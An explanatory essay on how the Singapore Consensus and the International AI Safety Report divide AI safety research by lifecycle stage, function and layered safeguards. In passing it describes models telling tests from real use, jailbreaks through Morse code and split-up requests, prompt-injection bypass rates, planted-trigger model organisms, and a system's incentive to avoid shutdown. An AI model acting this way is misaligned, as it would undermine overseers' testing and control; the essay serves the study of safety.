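# Research priority documents that divide AI safety by lifecycle stage: the Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report

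## Research priority documents and the stages of an AI system's life

A research priority document is a published list of research topics that a group of experts or institutions agrees deserve effort and money. A recent example in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, is the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. It grew out of a conference in Singapore in April 2025, and a second edition followed another conference in May 2026. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide range of tasks or that developers can adapt to do so. The Singapore Consensus groups its topics mostly by stage in the life of a system: assessing risk, developing trustworthy systems, controlling them after release and, since 2026, making society resilient to the harms that still occur.

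### What a list of research topics is for

The organisers of the first conference argued in SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that safety research is more effective when people broadly agree on which areas are valuable and which come first. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, expect the list to inform research funding, technical standards and coordination between countries. They also state that the paper is "not a policy document". A commentary on the OECD's AI policy site, *Strengthening global AI safety*, adds that the Consensus gives governments and developers a common language. Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025), who coordinated the writing of the first edition, found that researchers were using the same terms in incompatible ways, so they set definitions for the document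 in a glossary, without claiming that these were better than other definitions.

For that first edition, a planning committee of eight researchers prepared a draft from existing research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They sent it to everyone attending the conference (more than 100 people from 11 countries) and revised it over several rounds of comments. The 2026 edition has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, drawn from AI companies, government safety institutes, universities and civil society. They all took part as individuals, so an OpenAI employee's participation does not commit OpenAI to anything. "Consensus" means the points on which the writers found broad agreement after feedback.

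*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a review of evidence rather than a research priority document. It sets out what researchers know about AI capabilities, risks and safeguards, and makes no specific policy recommendations. It reports, for instance, that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. Casper and Mindermann respond to the same development by calling for research on evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested.

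Research priority documents list topics to study and impose no legal duties, unlike regulations such as the European Union's AI Act, which legally require developers to identify and assess risks. A company safety policy falls between the two, since it is a developer's own statement of how it will manage risk. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025. Most of these commitments are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of the practices legal requirements.

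The categories overlap. For example, the 2026 Consensus has a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision. The report contains principles and recommended practices as well as open research questions.

### One chatbot, from training data to withdrawal

A model is the trained program. A system is the model plus the filters, tools, interface and other components that make it usable. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as one of a system. ChatGPT combines several models of different sizes with a chat window, content processing, web access and connections to other applications. The early stages of a chatbot's life produce a model, and the later ones concern a system.

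The first stage is data collection. Developers and data workers gather a huge number of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates, and filter out harmful or private material. Developers can do some safety work at this stage by removing examples that contain dangerous knowledge before the model learns from them.

In pretraining, the developer exposes the model to billions or trillions of these examples, from which it learns general knowledge and patterns. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model. Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that models at this stage often behave erratically and follow instructions poorly.

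Post-training makes the base model useful. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The developer can base the rewards on human preferences, or use a program to check the outputs when the task has a right answer, as in mathematics and coding. Next, during system integration, the developer adds the interface, perhaps a filter that blocks harmful questions or answers, and increasingly scaffolding, which is extra software that lets the model plan ahead and act.

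Testing happens at more than one point in this sequence. Developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, and according to the first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025), they do the same during system integration. The last step before deployment is typically a system card, a report on how the developer built the system, what it can do and how it performed in tests. Test results can change what developers do next. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

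Deployment means putting the system into use. It is internal when only the developer uses the system and external when customers or the public do. The 2025 Report noted that very little information about internal deployment was public. Internal deployment has become more important since then, because developers are using AI to automate major parts of their own safety work and oversight, according to Casper and Mindermann. Model release is easily confused with deployment but is a separate step. A company that releases a model gives others access to the model itself, either through an interface that programmers can build on or by publishing its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model.

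The developer then monitors the system by inspecting its inputs and outputs, collects feedback and updates it, often with more fine-tuning. This fine-tuning returns the model to post-training, so the stages form something closer to a loop.

The last stage of the chatbot's life is withdrawal, when the developer stops offering it. Neither full edition of the International AI Safety Report lists withdrawal as a stage. Withdrawing a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers is fairly simple. But a developer can't really withdraw an open-weight model, because people who have downloaded the weights still have them. Casper and Mindermann call the spread of risk from such models irreversible.

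The documents divide the lifecycle into different numbers of stages. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) has five, starting with pretraining. The 2025 edition has six because it adds data collection before pretraining. The 2026 edition also has six, but replaces "fine-tuning" with the broader term "post-training". A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) sorts technical safeguards into three stages, as does the companion report in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The companion report adapts its stages from international standards. It acknowledges that those standards suited systems with fairly clear boundaries between development, validation and deployment, and that agents blur these boundaries, but it keeps the stages so that its advice fits the rules and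 standards it is supposed to inform.

Dividing an AI system's life into stages is useful because each stage needs different resources and techniques, and sometimes a different company carries it out. A policy that restricts access to computing power therefore affects pretraining most, while a change in the rules on cross-border contract labour affects the people who label data.

### Six engineering terms and one rocket

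Much of the vocabulary in these documents comes from systems engineering:

- A *specification* is a definition of how the system should behave.
- *Validation* is checking that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users, developers or society.
- *Verification* is giving evidence or proof that the system meets its specification.
- *Assurance* is the broader process of determining whether a system performs as intended. It draws on specification, validation, design, implementation and verification.
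- *Control*, in the Singapore Consensus, is monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed.
- *Defence in depth* is the use of several layers of safeguards, so that the failure of one does not cause harm by itself.

NASA's software handbook treats validation as making sure that engineers have defined the right behaviours, which a team can get wrong even if it does everything else well.

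The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, involved all six. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, the rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, Lübeck and colleagues, 1996), the report of the official inquiry, traced the loss to the inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's attitude and movement. Its design was practically the same as on the older Ariane 4. One line of its software changed the format of a number that depended on horizontal velocity. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, so the number grew too large to convert and the unit shut itself down. The routine that needed this number had no purpose on Ariane 5, because the new rocket had a different launch preparation sequence.

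The specification was wrong in two places. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, and the specification also required the unit to stop its processor after any software exception. Verification went fairly well. The supplier followed the specification, and the tests of the unit's tolerance of its physical environment exceeded what Ariane 5 required.

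Validation failed because nobody checked that the specification suited the new rocket. A ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault. Engineers had planned to include the real units in simulations of the complete flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software stand-ins instead. Assurance was the full series of reviews and tests. Lions and colleagues list these as running from single pieces of equipment, through software and stage integration, to validation of the full system. The board said the review process contributed to the failure.

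Control was also present, since the on-board computer monitored the active unit and would switch to a standby if that unit failed. The standby was the defence in depth, but it had the same hardware and software as the active unit and failed from the same cause at almost the same moment.

Dung and Mai illustrate that last point with arithmetic. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten, and harm follows only when all ten fail together, the chance of harm depends on whether the failures are independent. If they are, the chance is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail together, the chance is still one in ten, so nine of them add no protection. Dung and Mai then compare seven techniques for making AI behave as intended against seven general ways such techniques might fail. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, though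 not all.

Placing safeguards at different stages of the lifecycle, then, does not by itself make them independent. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety for AI that learns an internal simulation of its surroundings, recommends layers that rely on partly separate observations, models and authority. Company policies can be vague on this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 10% for its proof that its deployment safeguards were sufficient. The company asserted that if one layer failed the others would hold, but gave no specific reason to think they would be enough.

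### The 2015 list

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) used several of these engineering terms to organise AI safety research ten years before the first Singapore Consensus. It was first published in *AI Magazine* in 2015 and drew on comments from people at a conference on the future of AI that year. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, Daniel Dewey then worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Max Tegmark is a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter based on the paper's list of priorities.

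The paper also covers economics, law and ethics, but its computer science section is the part that has remained influential. That section matches each way an AI system can fail to perform as desired with one of four areas of research. It poses a question for every area except security.

| Heading | Research problem | Question in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving that a system has certain formal properties | "Did I build the system right?" |
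| Validity | Making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements has no unwanted behaviours or consequences | "Did I build the right system?" |
| Security | Preventing deliberate manipulation by unauthorised parties | None |
| Control | Giving people meaningful control over a system once it is running | "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" |

Software engineers had long distinguished between the first two questions, and Russell and colleagues explain the difference using proofs of the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even when such a proof is flawless, the system can be harmful if φ is false in the real world or if ψ is itself a mistake. The first case resembles what happened to Ariane 5, whose engineers had reasoned that the horizontal number would stay within safe limits. The paper illustrates the second with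 a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, when the requirement should have concerned how clean the floor was. The robot can satisfy its orders perfectly by repeatedly dumping its dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again.

Validity needs its own heading because more proof does not help with the second kind of error. To prove that a specification is good, an engineer would need a separate formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against, and no such definition exists.

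The paper then applies the same four headings to far more capable future systems. Under the heading of control, it argues that a system which picks the actions that best complete its task has a reason to avoid being switched off, and it calls for research on designs without that tendency.

Russell and Tegmark both sat on the planning committee for the 2025 Singapore Consensus and are on the steering committee for the 2026 edition. The 2015 paper's influence shows in the glossary of each edition, which pairs validation with the question "did I build the right system?" and verification with "did I build the system right?" Tegmark and colleagues also reuse a line that the 2015 paper had quoted from the computer scientists Weld and Etzioni, who warned in 1994 that society would reject autonomous agents unless there were credible means of making them safe.

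The Consensus changed some of the 2015 categories. Security no longer has its own heading, and the glossary omits the question about fixing a badly built system, although control remains a major area. "Validity" now means how well a test measures what it claims to measure, and "validation" has taken over the older sense. In 2015, "verification" meant high confidence that a system satisfies formal constraints, while in the Consensus it can also rest on qualitative evidence. This weaker standard is probably unavoidable for chatbots, since existing formal methods, as Tegmark and colleagues acknowledge, cannot give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced systems.

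### Sorting by time and sorting by function

The lifecycle stages sort safety work by when people do it, while the four headings of 2015 sort it mostly by what it achieves. Each heading addresses a kind of failure, and a researcher could work on security, for example, at any point in a system's life. Control is a partial exception because it is defined as something that happens after the system begins to operate.

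For a chatbot, the two ways of sorting give different groupings:

| Work on the chatbot | When | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Removing weapons-related text from the training data | Before pretraining | Prevention |
| Comparing how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model | Before release, and again after major updates | Assessment of risk |
| Filtering questions and answers | Built before release, runs afterwards | Detection and prevention |
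| Looking for accounts that misuse the chatbot | After release | Detection |
| Reporting and responding to incidents | After release | Recovery |

The Singapore Consensus divides research partly by period of time and partly by function. Development is a period, while risk assessment is a function that developers need before, during and after development. Control is partly a period and partly a function.

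The filter in the third row is hard to classify because its category depends on where the system's boundary is drawn, even though the filter does the same thing either way. Tegmark and colleagues use a similar example, an external filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, to illustrate how their areas overlap. If the system is the language model alone, the filter acts on it from outside and counts as control. If the filter is part of the system, building it counts as development. The area numbers in their caption do not fit this reading and look like a misprint.

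One remedy is to record both a safeguard's function and its lifecycle stage. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* lists functions, such as prevention, detection, isolation and recovery, separately from its six lifecycle stages. A safeguard may serve several functions, but it has only one primary stage, which is where it first interrupts the chain of events that leads to harm.

Other researchers, Dung and Mai, drop stages altogether. They distinguish forward alignment, which aims at safety through training and design, from backward alignment, which limits the harm from systems whose training did not fully succeed. Backward alignment includes both attempts to break a model before its release and monitoring of its users afterwards. A list sorted by stage puts these under different headings, so a funder who wanted to know how much research goes into catching bad behaviour would have to add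 up entries from several chapters.

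## The International AI Safety Report: how it divides risk management

The International AI Safety Report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where the governments present agreed to support a shared scientific review of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired every edition. An interim version came out in May 2024 for the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 for the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026 for the India summit. Two shorter Key Updates appeared in 2025, between the full editions.

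Every edition of the International AI Safety Report has a chapter on managing risk, and its headings have changed each time. The headings matter for research priorities because the Singapore Consensus adopted much of their structure.

### Who writes it, and why it recommends no policies

A team of more than 30 researchers wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists read the early drafts (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). A consolidated draft then went to an advisory panel of government nominees, a group of senior scientists, and reviewers from companies and civil society. All of them could comment, but the writers decided what to change. Bengio and colleagues count 29 nations, plus the UN, the OECD and the EU, on the 2026 panel. The United States had a nominee in 2024 and 2025 but is not on the 2026 list.

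Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, explained that he had excluded companies from the interim version to avoid conflicts of interest. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed both full editions, and OpenAI joined them for the second. Panel members could record their objections to the interim version. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, thought its tone was too negative and could undermine its effect on policymakers. He also called the lack of human rights assessments a significant omission.

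The full editions recommend no specific policies. Bengio and colleagues want governments to be able to act on their own values while working from the same science. That makes sense for a panel with nominees from China, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom, who would otherwise have to agree on how much risk is acceptable, which science can't settle. But the 2026 edition does advise companies that develop open-weight models not to release them without evaluating the risks.

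### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report's main concern is what it calls the evidence dilemma. AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may lock in ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to those risks.

Writing for the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* ended on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out in January 2025, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, including a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note telling readers that AI had gained capabilities since the report's risk assessments were written. The Key Updates were a response to this pace. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl argued in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a single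 yearly report could not keep up.

Faster reviews shorten the wait, but some evidence appears only after people start using a system. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models, so a developer relying on those benchmarks would have missed the change.

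Even with better evidence of a risk, a company can have little reason to reduce it, because other people bear the harm or a less careful competitor would release first.

If-then commitments partly address this problem. A developer decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability, so the safeguards can apply before anyone proves that harm has occurred. But these commitments depend on tests that can detect the capability, and companies rarely state in their policies how much risk a threshold represents. Nuclear regulation is much more exact. In an example from Bengio's interim version, operators must keep the estimated chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant below one in a million.

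### Three chapters side by side

The table matches the headings of the three risk management chapters by subject. In the January 2025 column, the entries on training, monitoring and privacy are subheadings under "Risk mitigation and monitoring".

| Subject | Interim, May 2024 | First full edition, January 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the risks are hard to manage | In the chapter on risks | General challenges for risk management and policymaking | Technical and institutional challenges |
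| Procedures | Risk management and safety engineering | Risk management overview | Risk management practices |
| Assessment | Mostly in a separate chapter on methods | Risk identification and assessment | Within risk management practices |
| Making models safer | Training more trustworthy models | Training more trustworthy models | Technical safeguards and monitoring |
| Watching and stepping in | Monitoring and intervention | Monitoring and intervention | Technical safeguards and monitoring |
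| Fairness | Technical approaches to fairness and representation | No heading | No heading |
| Privacy | Privacy methods | Technical methods for privacy | No heading |
| Open-weight models | No heading | In the chapter on risks | Open-weight models |
| Societal resilience | No heading | No heading | Building societal resilience |

The biggest change in the first full edition, published in January 2025, was to make assessment part of risk management. The interim version had put most of its material on benchmarks, audits and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) in a separate chapter before its discussion of risks. The full edition also sorted common practices into five stages: identifying risks, assessing them, evaluating whether they are acceptable, mitigating them, and governing the whole process. The 2026 edition merges assessment and evaluation into one stage.

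These are stages in an organisation's procedure and can recur at any point in a system's life. Only the chapter's section on technical safeguards follows the stages of a system's life.

That section became more chronological. In the interim version, "monitoring and intervention" covered both a person approving an AI system's decisions and a watermark, a hidden pattern that marks content as AI-generated. The second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report*, published in November 2025, put human approval under deployment and watermarks under monitoring after deployment. The 2026 edition kept this division.

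The chapter's title also changed in 2026, dropping the word "technical". Bengio had left political, legal and social measures out of the interim version, though he called them equally important. The 2026 chapter covers company safety policies and laws such as California's SB 53, which sets transparency requirements for safety policies and incident reporting. This wider scope draws attention to whether anyone will use the available techniques, which a list of them doesn't address. Formal verification, for example, has seen little use in the AI products people buy.

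Open-weight models moved from the chapter on risks to the one on managing them, since several safeguards that work for other models are easy to remove from these. Societal resilience is entirely new. It means the ability of society to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. For a biological attack, Bengio and colleagues list a measure for each:

- *Resist:* companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences.
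- *Absorb:* health services trace contacts and quarantine people.
- *Recover:* governments draw on stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics.
- *Adapt:* countries strengthen their shared biosecurity rules.

Resilience in one place can depend on another. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work.

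There is little evidence on how well such measures work against harms from AI, and most examples come from other fields. Funding is also small. The UK AI Security Institute awarded up to £4 million in seed grants for protecting societal systems, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes this money will support.

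### What the focus on "emerging risks" leaves out

The 2026 edition is narrower than the first full edition. It covers only "emerging risks", which it defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and no longer covers bias, privacy, copyright or environmental impacts. It has eight headings for individual risks, down from thirteen. Most of the cuts were to systemic risks, which follow from widespread use of AI across society. These went from six headings to two, the labour market and human autonomy.

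Bengio and colleagues give two reasons. The evidence dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is most limited, so a careful review is most useful there. Other bodies, including a new United Nations scientific panel on AI, can cover the broader effects.

The second reason explains the choice better than the first. The 2026 edition still covers AI-generated media, for which it reports robust evidence, so thin evidence can't be what decides whether a risk is included. A division of labour with the UN is a reasonable ground for leaving topics out, but it means that the 2026 headings are not a full list of AI risks.

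The cuts also remove some information about the remaining safeguards. Bengio's interim version warned that removing toxic or private material from training data can change which groups appear in it and make the model more biased. This matters to developers who filter data for safety. The 2026 edition mentions cultural bias in deciding what counts as harmful and discusses how to train models when people disagree about values, but it no longer treats fairness as a separate topic.

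Fairness also fits badly into a list sorted by stage, because its methods would fall under several headings. The interim version described methods for correcting the data before training, changing how the model learns, and adjusting its outputs afterwards. Developers combined them because no single method was enough.

### Layers of defence

All the editions recommend layering safeguards because no single safeguard is reliable. The usual picture is a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where a hazard gets through only if the holes line up.

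The first layer in the November 2025 Key Update is training. Developers can remove dangerous material from the data, or reward the model for refusing harmful requests. Removing material seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. It can also make the model less useful to customers, because the coding skill they pay for is useful to hackers too.

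The second layer is the product. Developers can check user inputs, the model's internal computations, its written reasoning and its outputs. They can also make an agent ask for confirmation before it acts. The third layer operates after deployment and includes watermarks and other tools for tracing AI-generated content. The fourth layer is societal resilience.

The layers do different jobs. An output filter can stop a harmful answer from reaching anyone. Watermarks usually help investigators trace content only after it is in circulation, and people can often remove them. A developer who uses both therefore still has only one chance to block the answer.

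The Key Update reports that sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. They used prompt injection, which here means giving a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. The figure comes from developers' own reports on major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, and the attackers' success rate fell over that period.

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a success rate of one half over ten attempts would mean only about 7% per attempt, because 0.93 multiplied by itself ten times is roughly one half. An attacker who can keep trying will therefore probably soon beat a safeguard that stops 93% of attacks. Real attackers learn from their failures, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

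Layers are supposed to help with this, but Dung and Mai's arithmetic showed that the benefit disappears if the layers always fail together. Most real systems probably fall somewhere between that and fully independent failures.

Suppose each layer misses 10% of harmful requests, and 1% of harmful requests use a trick that beats every layer. The layers fail independently on the other 99%. Each layer must then miss 1/11 of that 99%, since 0.01 + 0.99 × 1/11 = 0.10. With *n* layers, the share of harmful requests that gets through is 0.01 + 0.99 × (1/11)ⁿ.

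| Number of layers | Independent failures | 1% of requests beat every layer | Layers always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.007% | 10% |

In the middle column, the second layer helps a lot and the fourth adds almost nothing. The total cannot fall below 1%, because the shared trick works that often. Even this small overlap means three layers let through about eleven times as many attacks as three independent layers would. At that point, the developer would gain more from finding the trick than from adding another layer with the same weakness.

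Bengio and colleagues describe users who split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and ask them in separate conversations. For example, someone who wants to start a car without its key might ask how to reach the ignition switch in one conversation and which wires to connect in another. Refusal training, an input filter and an output filter could all miss this if each examines only one conversation at a time.

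Layers can also share weaknesses when developers build them on the same or similar models. A few models underlie many applications, and even models from different companies seem to process information in similar ways. A filter built on a second company's model may therefore be less independent than it looks.

An attacker can defeat layers that share no weakness by finding a way past each one and combining the methods. The Key Update reports research in which attacks designed to break each layer succeeded against several at once. The multiplication in the table assumes that failures are accidental, so it underestimates the risk from a deliberate attacker.

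This is a good argument for putting some layers outside the AI system. A company that screens DNA orders examines the order itself, so a prompt that gets past a chatbot and its filters doesn't affect the screening. Bengio and colleagues include controls of this kind in their account of layered defence. They add that layers are mainly useful against accidents, malfunctions and misuse, and probably do less about systemic risks such as job losses, which a system can cause while working as intended.

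### From evidence gaps to research topics

Bengio and his co-writers restructured the first full edition to highlight gaps in the evidence, which brought the review much closer to a priority list. In the 2026 edition, most sections on risks and safeguards have a passage on such gaps.

The 2026 edition also gives the strengths and limits of each technical safeguard. For instance, machine unlearning (further training meant to suppress a dangerous ability) can target specific knowledge, but the results are often fragile and it can damage other abilities. These limits are easy to restate as a research topic, namely finding a form of unlearning that lasts and leaves the rest of the model intact.

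Some of the same people worked on the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, including Sören Mindermann, scientific lead of the Report's interim version and first full edition, and Stephen Casper, who was in the writing group for all three editions. The first edition of the Consensus turned the Report's categories of assessment, training and monitoring into three areas of research: assessment, development and control. Bengio and colleagues in turn cite the Consensus in 2026 as an expert-led initiative on research priorities.

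The 2026 edition identifies missing evidence on how well safeguards work in real use, whether resilience measures are effective, and how AI companions affect people over the long term. It doesn't rank these gaps or make recommendations, so funders have to judge for themselves which would be most valuable to fill.

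## The 2025 Singapore Consensus: assessment, development, control

The first Singapore Consensus came out on 8 May 2025, twelve days after a one-day meeting in Singapore. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, organised the meeting with support from the country's digital ministry, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025*. An earlier conference, in December 2023, had settled on 12 questions about the future of AI. The minister for digital development opened the 2025 meeting by saying that participants would "move from questions to action" (Teo, 2025, *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*). She wanted a roadmap for safety research, and said that important research often fails to reach the policy discussions that most need it.

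The Singapore meeting came two months after the February 2025 summit in Paris, where the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign a joint declaration on AI. Max Tegmark told Davies (2025), in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, that Paris "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". Singapore decided not to wait for the next global summit, which was a year away in India.

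### Who wrote it

The planning committee had eight members: Dawn Song and Stuart Russell of Berkeley; Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing; Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj of the Mila institute in Montreal; Tegmark of MIT; and Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists them before the others who coordinated the writing with Tegmark.

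The committee based its draft on the *International AI Safety Report* and more than a dozen other agendas and surveys, including some from the UK AI Security Institute and the US standards agency NIST. Participants then commented in writing and in person. Most of the content therefore existed before participants arrived in Singapore, which helps explain why the document appeared so soon afterwards. The Center for AI Safety observed in *AISN 54 OpenAI updates restructure plan* that the document breaks no new technical ground.

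The contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Others came from the AI safety institutes of the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and from the European Union's AI Office. The Chinese contributors worked at universities and research institutes, such as Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

The contributor list includes nobody from a US federal agency or a Chinese company that builds large models. The Center for AI Safety reported that every government AI safety institute took part, including the American one. Someone from the US institute may have attended without contributing to the text, but the list is not evidence of US government support.

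All contributors gave their own views rather than their employers'. This weakens Tegmark's further claim to Davies that governments and technology companies have reached a consensus on AI safety. No government or company had to sign anything in Singapore, which probably made agreement easier than it had been in Paris.

The Singapore Consensus covers only technical research that makes general-purpose AI more trustworthy, rather than just more powerful. This includes research on general-purpose agents but not on chess programs. It excludes AI policy research, although a few of its topics come close, such as how well companies' risk management works and how institutions should adapt to AI. It describes technical solutions as necessary but not sufficient for safety, and it does not rank its topics.

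### Risk assessment

Risk assessment means estimating how severe and how likely a harm is. Developers use these estimates to decide whether a risk has crossed a threshold that calls for action, such as adding a safeguard. Song and colleagues cover risk assessment in seven subsections, two more than *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

*Audit techniques and benchmarks* are the tests themselves. Tests of an AI system's values can give very different results depending on simple design choices. Researchers also have to keep tests secure and up to date so that developers can't tune a model to do well on them.

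*Metrology*, the science of measurement, covers whether a test result means what people take it to mean. A model's score on a deception test, for instance, might reflect its skill at taking tests (weak internal validity), fail to carry over to real use (weak external validity), or measure something other than deception (weak construct validity). Better measurement would also let developers reduce their safety margins, which have to be large when they can't tell whether a model is just below a danger threshold or well above it.

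*Dangerous capability and propensity assessment* covers what a system can do and how often it tends to do it. Researchers discovered only after one system's release that it consistently gave bomb-building instructions to people who asked in Morse code. Testers cannot try every code and language, so the research problem is to find efficient ways of inferring that a model has a rare or suppressed ability, even if nobody has found the input that brings it out.

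*Loss-of-control risk assessment* concerns AI that operates outside human control, with no clear way for people to regain it. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. One proposal is to estimate how likely each of the most promising control methods is to work. A group at MIT has begun to do this for nested oversight, in which a weaker AI system supervises a stronger one, which may in turn supervise one that is stronger still. Every level of supervision has to work. If there are three levels, and each works 90% of the time independently of the others, all three work together only about 73% of the time.

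*Downstream impact assessment and forecasting* covers effects on society. To study how a chatbot affects its users' mental health, researchers could proceed as in drug trials, starting with a small controlled study and gradually expanding to ordinary use. That doesn't work for harms that have yet to occur. For these, Song and colleagues recommend methods from nuclear safety and aviation that few people in AI use. One is event tree analysis, in which an analyst starts with a single failure and traces the sequences of events that could follow.

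*System safety assessment* includes the organisation around an AI system. For example, if a company's testers see alarming behaviour, the risk depends partly on whether they can report it to senior managers who can act on it. The research problem is to assess whether the AI system and the organisation together stay safe when a person makes a mistake, an insider is hostile or a component fails.

*Secure evaluation infrastructure* would let outsiders test a model thoroughly without exposing the developer's secrets. Ideally, the evaluators could not read the model's parameters, and the developer could not see exactly which tests they ran. Such arrangements are possible, but researchers still have to work out how much access each kind of test requires.

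### Development

The development chapter's three subsections follow the usual order of engineering: deciding what the system should do, building it, and checking the result.

Satisfying even a single user is a difficult problem under *specification and validation*, because a person's preferences change and sometimes contradict each other. In assistance games, one line of research on this problem, the AI system starts out uncertain about what the user wants and learns it along the way, instead of following a fixed instruction to the letter.

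Having many users also brings open disagreement, which Song and colleagues call a "fundamentally unsolvable problem". They suggest looking for procedures that people would accept even when they dislike the outcome, as many do with voting. One place to start is social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision.

*Design and implementation* is the longest of the three. It covers training data, resistance to attacks, truthfulness and several other topics. Harmful material in training data sometimes makes a model less safe and sometimes makes it safer, so the evidence for filtering it out is mixed. Truthfulness is hard to define because a false statement can be a lie or a mistake, and it is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. Researchers can only sometimes determine what a model treats as true by examining its internal workings. When they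 can't, they have no way to distinguish a dishonest model from a mistaken one.

Another part of the design subsection is about avoiding hazardous capabilities. It describes AI systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence (here meaning skill at a task).

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins | Low | Low | High |
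| Robotic lawnmower | High | Low | Low |
| Future self-driving car that outperforms any human driver | High | Low | High |
| Artificial general intelligence | High | High | High |

The car has two of the three properties but would still pose a negligible risk of loss of control, because it can only drive. Systems with all three are the hardest to control, so designers could try to leave one out by building a system that doesn't act on its own, removing its knowledge of risky subjects, or limiting how skilled it becomes. The first option conflicts with what AI companies are trying to sell, since more powerful agents are a core focus of their work.

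Testing a system in isolation does not give developers all the evidence they need for *verification*. A self-driving car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, which behave differently. Such failures are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, and Song and colleagues call for a mix of theory, simulation and field tests to find them.

Researchers also have to verify the safety methods themselves. One way is to build a model organism, a simplified AI system with a deliberate fault, much as medical researchers study mice with an induced disease. Researchers might train a model to behave harmfully whenever its input contains a certain trigger, then check whether a safety method detects the fault. Because they planted the fault, they know what the method should find.

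Red-teaming doesn't fit neatly into this order. People usually attack a finished system to test whether it is safe, but Song and colleagues also want researchers to attack specifications, looking for loopholes that a system might exploit. The same skills could serve for either job, but the two jobs would appear in different subsections.

### Control

The control chapter also has three subsections. The first, *AI system monitoring*, covers intervention as well. It begins with methods that resemble ordinary cybersecurity and content moderation. For example, a company can look for users who seem to be misusing its chatbot, but a determined user can spread suspicious requests over several accounts. Stricter monitoring may block outside researchers who are testing the chatbot for flaws. The research problem is to identify risky behaviour with few false alarms.

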